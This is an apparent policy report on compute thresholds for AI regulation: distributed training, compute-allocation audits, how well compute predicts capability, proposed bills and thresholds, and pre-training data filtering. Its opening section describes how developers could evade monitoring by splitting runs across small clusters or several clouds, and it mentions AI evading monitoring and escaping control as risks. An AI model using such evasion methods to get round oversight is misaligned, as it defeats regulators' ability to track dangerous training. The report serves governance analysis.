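A dishonest developer might avoid detection by spreading a training run across many sites that are each too small to attract attention. In ordinary training, thousands of chips have to be close together because they exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites can each work on their own copy of the model and exchange updates less often, over slower links. This doesn't reduce the number of operations that count towards a threshold, so an honest developer would report them as usual.

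Under the strictest treaty proposal, a cluster of 16 H100s could operate without monitoring because it would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. A hundred such clusters working together could do it in about a week at full efficiency, or a month if slow connections wasted three-quarters of their capacity. The reporting rule for computing clusters in President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 had a related weakness. It covered only clusters with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, so sites joined by slower links could have fallen outside it.

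Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how efficiently such runs could work with different types and numbers of chips. He recommends that governments require owners to register clusters that exceed either a set computing speed or a set amount of chip memory. A memory limit helps because each site has to hold the model while training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. A developer could split a larger model between sites, but the sites would have to exchange data at every training step, which is very slow over ordinary internet connections.

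*The Closing Window* also considers memory limits and says that if these limits prove insufficient, governments may have to reduce the permitted cluster size, which would bring many more owners under supervision. Internet providers could look for the regular bursts of traffic that distributed training might produce, though a skilled adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. Rahman's other countermeasures include chip tracking, whistleblower protection and forensic accounting, in which investigators look for purchases and payments that a company's declared work does not explain.

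Splitting a job within one cloud company should be easier to catch. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examined how developers might divide or alter their workloads to avoid regulation, and concluded that cloud companies could probably detect it. Their conclusion depends on what a cloud company can see, and a developer that rents from five companies under five names leaves each with only a fraction of the evidence.

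### Auditing a whole company's workloads

Auditing a whole company's compute removes the need to decide which operations belong to which model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies account for every hour their chips run and publish the share used to make AI more capable. A rule that caps this share, such as California's proposed SB 27, would need these figures.

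Each company would keep a log of its computing jobs. For each research job, the log would record the owner, which chips were used and for how long, and the code and data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent. For customer use, it would record the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the results.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Work that improves capabilities at all would count as capabilities work, even if it also helped safety. That would include experiments, data preparation, training and the use of internal coding agents for any of these. The company would convert time on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

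In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Another 2% serves customers but also counts because it produces material that the company later trains on, which brings the total to 66%. The company might publish such figures every two weeks, along with an estimate of the errors, conversion rates for its chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to be legally liable for false figures as soon as possible, which could be done by including the figures in financial disclosures.

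Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. Two of the attacks that worry them most are using outside computers that never appear in the log and labelling capabilities research as something else. Mislabelling can happen without anyone planning to lie, since researchers under pressure to stay below a limit have a reason to call borderline work safety research. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if the company was trying to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and no company has yet shown that it can achieve it. In the blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

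Whether an error of 6% is small enough depends on the limit. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%.

The scheme counts adjusted chip-hours, not operations, so it would not directly measure a single model's training compute. But an auditor could use its logs to find the jobs that produced a particular model, including those that generated its synthetic data, and convert their chip-hours into FLOP. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even rules that never mention compute need this kind of accounting. For example, a company that had promised to wait before using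 a new model for research could break that promise by running the model on chips that no auditor knew about.

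## Whether training compute still predicts what a model can do

Even an accurate count of training operations is of little use to a regulator if the total has little to do with the model's abilities. More compute reliably gives a better model when a developer changes nothing else, but regulators have to compare models that different companies trained in different years with different methods.

### The evidence for a link

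Researchers find scaling laws by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. In 2020 a team led by Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both later co-founded Anthropic, found that if developers choose the best model size for each budget,

loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Because loss falls smoothly as compute increases, a developer can train a few small models and use them to forecast the loss of a much larger one.

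Training compute predicts what a model can do only if developers use the compute in similar ways. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. In 2024 the researcher David Owen tested whether compute also predicts benchmark scores, using models whose training compute differed by up to a factor of 100,000. When he extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute, his forecasts of the average score on a set of hard reasoning tasks were off by 6 percentage points, while his forecasts for single tasks were typically off by 18. Compute thus predicted general ability fairly well but individual skills much less well,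 and regulators are often worried about an individual skill, such as finding software flaws.

### Hooker's critique and the arrival of reasoning models

Sara Hooker published the first full case against compute thresholds in July 2024, in her essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. A model's abilities also depend on what people do with it after training.

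One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023, which did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in spring 2024. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Hooker recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and an index that combines several measures of risk.

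Her examples mostly set older models against newer ones with better data, so a defender could reply that compute still predicted ability among models of the same age. Two months later OpenAI released o1, and reasoning models made that reply harder to sustain. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. In April 2026, its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked the change to reasoning models.

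### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

Outsiders long had to guess how much of this progress came from pre-training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pre-training loss, going back to GPT-3.5. The accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposed loss as a shared measure of progress across the industry. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values.

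oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists several of the figures that Kaplan used in his reply. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
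| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |

If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% on average. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting the next token, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Models that do not reason would need more than two and a half years to gain that much at 6 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the similar gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

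These figures show that pre-training compute alone is a poor guide to capability. They do not show that total training compute is a poor guide, because the total also includes reinforcement learning and OpenAI has not published it for these models. If o3 needed far more post-training compute than GPT-4o, a threshold that counts post-training would have reflected the difference.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

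Cotra and Denain of METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pre-training loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten. The summary also describes a tentative METR note that found no matching break in two capability indices. The note suggests that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer, so benchmark scores can rise for reasons that loss does not measure.

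The faster fall in loss may be due partly to larger training runs, not only to better methods. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and moved to larger runs. Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the research from those of the larger runs without the compute totals for those models.

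McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is the only one of these disclosures that is directly about the number of operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that many took considerably less and that the totals include post-training. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that estimate is right, the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP took less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4.

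McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Nesov's working guess for Claude Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26. Its successor, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 on the Epoch index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2's training compute could be above or below the 10^26 line. It is also unclear whether McCandlish's totals include any compute that larger Claude models used to write training data.

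### Better training methods

Algorithmic progress is the most general reason that training compute becomes a less reliable predictor of capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines a trend in capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. It finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This is towards the lower end of published estimates, which range from threefold to sixtyfold.

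Even a much slower pace would quickly weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a developer can match a model that once took 10^26 FLOP with an eighth as much compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold left at 10^26 FLOP would then cover only models that would once have taken at least 8 × 10^26. To keep covering the same capability, officials would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10^25.

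| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after three years for what first took 10^26 FLOP | Cost at $1 per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10^25 | $12.5 million |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^20 | $460 |

After three years, the model would still be just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 at the twofold rate, but below it at any of the faster rates.

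The last row is hard to believe, and there is a good reason not to extend the fastest estimates that far. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient makes a 10^20 FLOP run only 10% more efficient. Researchers who measure progress on the largest models would then overestimate how fast small models improve.

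Gains from better methods partly depend on more compute, because a company may need large training runs to benefit from its best ideas. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more costly models. New results have tended to come from expensive models, though cheap models later catch up with them.

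### Distillation and reuse

A developer can also obtain abilities that somebody else's compute produced, through distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek measured the effect in January 2025, starting from a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. After large-scale reinforcement learning, that model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with DeepSeek's stronger model R1, it scored 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

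If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Pre-training the original model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much. Fine-tuning would therefore add very little to the total counted under a threshold based on the student model's own training, and even the EU's broader count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

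Distillation needs a strong teacher, though, and the student in DeepSeek's experiment remained weaker than R1. Distillation is therefore better at spreading existing abilities than at creating new ones. A regulator that oversees the teacher gets some warning of what smaller models will soon be able to do, but this helps less if the teacher is in another country or its developer never releases it. Nesov speculates that one of Anthropic's Opus models may have been distilled from a larger Claude model. If he is right, McCandlish's totals are low partly because some of the compute went into training that larger model.

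Reusing a trained model's parameters has a similar effect. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers could stay below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, borrowing its components or expanding it into a larger one. Researchers have measured some of the savings:

- In 2022 a Google team expanded trained models into mixture-of-experts models, using about half as much compute as the original training. The results beat mixture-of-experts models that the team trained from scratch with the full amount.
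- In 2024 Nvidia cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch.

Laws can account for reuse more easily than for algorithmic progress, because officials can add the original model's compute to the total, as the FRONTIER Act would. For an open-weight model, they would first have to find out which model the developer started from.

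### Inference compute

Users can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute each time they run it. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of AIME problems with one answer to each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and using a separate scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases, so its training compute was too.

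Extra inference compute can make up for a smaller model. In a 2024 experiment, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave a small model and one 14 times larger the same total compute. The small model could do better by using more compute on each answer, as long as it already had some chance of solving the problem. On the hardest problems, the larger model usually did better. *Beyond Training* suggests, as an illustration, that extra inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. The experiments do not establish a general rate at which inference compute can replace training compute.

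This kind of improvement requires extra compute every time the model is used, whereas better training improves the model for every user at once. A criminal who needs 1,000 attempts at each step must have the compute to run them all. *The Closing Window* adds that if dangerous amounts of inference require large clusters, governments may already be monitoring the places where it could happen.

A limit in FLOP may restrict inference less than it seems to, because better chips and memory can let the same number of operations per second support more agent work. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over a period in which its raw computing power grew only 2.6 times.

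### Loss as an alternative measure

A threshold based on loss would solve part of the problem with compute thresholds, because it would still apply if a new method let a company reach a given loss with a tenth of the operations. Officials would not have to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

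Kaplan objects that a limit on training compute would misjudge models that improved through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

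Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as a start, but they warn that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

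Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others, including overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures would be available only after training.

### Whether the leading models still use the most compute

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and reply that the largest developers can use better methods too. At any given moment, the companies with the most compute should still have the most capable models, so regulators should still be able to use compute to decide where to look first.

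Training compute does not predict exactly how models rank. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 less than two months apart, and GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower despite its better pre-training. Companies also adopt important methods at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread continued into 2026, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Large-scale reasoning training may have caused both accelerations. Between the two, the same amount of compute would probably have produced different levels of capability at the two companies.

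But a filter only has to catch the models that deserve testing, not rank them. According to McCandlish, a filter of 10^26 FLOP applied to each model separately would have missed some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026. A filter of 10^25 might have caught all of them. Heim and Koessler propose a moving threshold of a tenth of the largest known training run, which would now be 5 × 10^25 if Grok 4 is still the largest. Whether that threshold would have caught those models depends on how far below 10^26 "considerably less" means.

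The reply is weaker for dangers that do not depend on a model being at the frontier. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear, unless society has found a defence. If the compute needed for a capability halves every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will match what once took 10^26 after about six and a half years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about two and a half years. Training compute can therefore help officials find the first model with a dangerous ability, but it may not help them identify the many smaller models that follow.

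This matters even more for a compute ceiling than for a compute filter. backslashN fears that McCandlish's statement undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov answers that the most dangerous abilities may still need more compute than small, unmonitored projects have. Neither has the compute totals to prove their claim.

### What data would decide the question

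The most useful missing data is the total compute used for each frontier model, divided into pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, with the training of any teacher model listed separately. Regulators would also need capability scores at several levels of inference compute, since a single score may not show how much a model improves when it runs for longer. The data should include models that companies keep for internal use.

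Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute, how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. These figures would help with rules on a company's total research compute, but because they cover the whole company, they would not show whether a single model's training compute predicts its abilities.

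If researchers knew each model's total training compute, they could check how many of the best performers in hacking or biology among models released in the same three months fell below a proposed threshold. If almost none did, period after period, compute would work as a first filter. Researchers could also record the smallest training run that reached a given dangerous score each year, which would show how fast the threshold had to fall and whether any compute ceiling could keep preventing models from reaching that score.

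Training the same model at several sizes, with old and new methods, would show how much algorithmic progress reaches small developers. Each run would cost about $10,000 at 10^22 FLOP, but only the largest companies could afford the comparison at 10^26. Davidson wants AI companies to publish more of their measurements of algorithmic progress.

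## Which developers a threshold catches

A threshold would work badly if it covered more developers than a regulator could supervise, even if it identified the right models. The number of developers it covers rises every year because companies spend more on training and each operation gets cheaper.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They estimated how much compute the world would devote to AI and divided it among models of different sizes, using four main assumptions:

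1. Compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3, the yearly growth in training compute among notable models from 2017 to 2023. The lower figure gets three times the weight, a choice Kumar and Manning call subjective.
2. Training released models takes 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
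3. The largest training run of each year usually takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share about 90% of training compute, the next tenfold band shares about 9%, and so on, much as in earlier years.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

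| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's counts, which Kumar and Manning cite, suggest that the forecast was close at first. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, one more than the forecast's median. By mid-April 2025 it had counted 30, six of them released in the previous two months, and had found two models above 10^26 FLOP. If developers had kept releasing three models a month above 10^25 FLOP, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the forecast's median but within its range.

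Kumar and Manning also applied their method to the years 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

The forecast is probably too low. It relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models for reasons such as wide citation or a training cost above $1 million. The database is more likely to miss smaller models, and the forecast excludes models that companies keep for internal use.

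A law could cover more or fewer models than these totals. The EU's AI Act does not apply to a model available only in China, and may not apply to some image and video generators, but it can cover companies that modify somebody else's model. There will also be far fewer developers than models, since the largest companies release several models a year.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both use a threshold ten times higher.

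*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the bill's main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only if a foreseeable and imminent risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

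Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government needs to be able to stop a dangerous model before going to court over it.

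Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

### 10^25 or 10^26

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, objected to the threshold. He wrote on 17 October that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

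Growth in training compute supports part of his argument. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap is about three years of growth. A start-up that spent roughly $10 million training a model on the scale the leaders had reached three years earlier could therefore come under frontier rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point about Europe in 2024. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he predicted that the EU's threshold of 10^25 would require it to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated.

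Public estimates do not support Sacks's figure of 10^27. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about half that much compute, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two models will exceed 10^27 by the end of 2026. Companies may have larger models whose compute they have not disclosed.

The argument for a 10^25 threshold is that better training methods have made runs of that size far more capable. At Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold gain each year, a 10^25 run matches a run of about 2 × 10^27 using methods from three years earlier. Even at a threefold rate, the equivalent is 2.7 × 10^26. Sam McCandlish says a 10^26 threshold applied to each model separately would also have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. California's SB 27 and AB 1 use 10^25 too.

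A threshold of 10^26 operations covers more if the law places duties on the developer. A company that has trained one model above the threshold then has to follow a safety framework and report incidents, even if its other models are smaller. Duties that apply to each release, such as publishing test results, would still not cover the smaller models.

### Who would owe duties

Cimino called the draft a translation of Anthropic's June policy framework into legislative language. That framework covers a developer only if it meets the 10^25 threshold and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

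Chen (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts five companies that meet these conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The list may be too short, because Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models and have enough money to meet the spending test. So do some large Chinese companies, though an American law might not apply to them.

The next table applies three rules to five invented developers. The last column uses the conditions in Anthropic's framework.

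| Developer | AI revenue | AI research spending | Largest run | 10^25 alone | 10^26 alone | 10^25 plus money test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | $60 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Growing software company | $600 million | $200 million | 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no products | None | $2 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
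| Mid-sized developer | $50 million | $400 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Market leader | $20 billion | $15 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If the bill keeps the money test, Sacks's objection fails for ordinary start-ups. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add only companies with large revenues or research budgets, such as the software company and the laboratory in the table.

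The software company is the example that best supports Sacks's argument. It might have built its product by further training another developer's open-weight model. The framework applies to companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, but does not specify whether the compute used to train the original model counts. If it does, a successful company could become subject to the frontier developer requirements after a small amount of fine-tuning. Congress could prevent this with a rule like the European Commission's one-third limit for modified models.

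The mid-sized developer already has basic duties under SB 53 because it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A federal law that overrode SB 53 and kept Anthropic's financial threshold would remove those duties.

### What compliance would cost

Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily, but EconoTimes reports no figure from him. Anthropic lists the obligations it wants without estimating what they would cost.

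A covered developer would have to write a safety framework, test its models for four kinds of risk and publish a risk report every six months. It would have to hire an outside evaluator and pay for regular attempts to break into its own systems. It would also have to protect its whole development environment against outsiders and disloyal employees. Security could well be the largest expense, since it affects how everyone at the company works, while the paperwork needs only a few specialists.

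Much of this cost would be fixed, so it would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $3 million a year. That would add 30% to the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million on one training run, but only 0.3% to the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on research. If compliance cost $100,000 instead, it would add 1% to the start-up's budget, which might make little difference. Sacks's argument against a threshold based on compute alone therefore depends on the cost of compliance, for which he has not given a figure.

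Chen makes a different argument about competition. Companies already above the thresholds have safety teams and reporting procedures, while a later entrant would have to build them when it crossed a threshold. Lighter duties at first, or a year to comply, would make this easier. A company that meets the money test could probably afford the expense, but it might still reach the market later.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would prefer product liability to government approval, and notes that the EU's strict liability rules apply from 9 December. Liability requires no compute threshold and no reports from a developer whose products cause no harm. But it might not be cheaper for small companies, because they might need insurance and one large claim could bankrupt them. It also works poorly for the disasters that frontier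 laws address, since no start-up could pay for a billion dollars of damage.

### Keeping the number current

A legislature can write the threshold into statute, so that changing it requires another law, as California did with SB 53. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, an earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department to the Legislature. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

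A fixed compute threshold makes planning easier, and it favours companies that can build stronger models without using more compute. Falling compute prices bring more small developers over the threshold, while better training methods allow more capable models to stay under it. These effects don't offset each other, so a law can end up regulating a growing number of harmless models and also missing a growing number of dangerous ones.

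Letting an agency change the threshold is, in theory, faster than amending the law. The European Commission can change its own threshold but has not done so. Anthropic recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. It adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later if dangerous models take less compute to train. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise the threshold, which would protect developers from a stricter rule and leave the public with the risk from better training methods.

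Companies with lobbyists are likely to benefit most from agency discretion over the threshold. A small developer could lose out if the threshold changed after it had planned a training run, though officials could exempt runs already under way. Kumar and Manning point out that governments can also keep the threshold unchanged and either hire more staff or reduce the duties on less risky models.

A third method ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. By contrast, their median forecast for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP implies 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

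That steady number follows largely from their assumptions. In a typical simulated year, the largest run takes about 16% of training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it share 90%. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is about 39% as large as the biggest:

0.90 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14 models

The result of this calculation depends on how concentrated the industry is, but not on how fast compute grows. If the largest run took half of all training compute, the same formula would give about five models.

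A relative threshold suits a regulator with a fixed staff, but as the leading developers train larger models, it releases other developers from their duties even though their models may still be dangerous. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nearly every model with a public compute estimate would fall below it, including any that had just become dangerous.

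The regulator would also have to know how large the biggest run was, which companies often keep secret. Developers could not plan if a competitor's announcement changed the rules overnight. To avoid this, Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator set the threshold for the next three months based on the largest model that exists at the start of that period.

California's SB 1047 tried to account for improvements in training methods. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also smaller ones that their developers expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model would have in 2024. This protects the public better than a fixed compute threshold, but it gives small developers little relief. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a model that costs less than $500,000 to train could be covered by 2027. The bill exempted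 developers who determined that their model could not cause massive harm, but required them to submit their reasoning to a new state office.

Adding a spending or revenue floor protects start-ups most directly, but it leaves out small companies with dangerous models. A floor can also go out of date. Anthropic suggested annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending, as examples in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (July 2025). Its 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million.

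Adjusting the floor for inflation would not keep the number of covered companies steady, because AI budgets can grow much faster than prices. A company that spends $125 million a year on AI research and doubles that budget annually will reach $1 billion in three years. Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley could come true this way, but only for companies that had become very large spenders.

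## Whether leaving data out keeps a capability out

Filtering a dataset costs little compared with training on it, so a rule on training data could apply even to small developers. Such a rule helps only if a model trained without hazardous material is less able to do harm and stays that way. Researchers test this by training two models the same way from scratch, one on the full dataset and one on a filtered version, and comparing their scores. They then try to restore the missing ability to see whether the difference lasts.

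### Language models trained without hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To build a filter, they used another model to extract technical terms from thousands of papers on hazardous biology, then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Building and running this two-stage filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

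The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions that measure knowledge related to biological weapons without being dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

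| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU (academic knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
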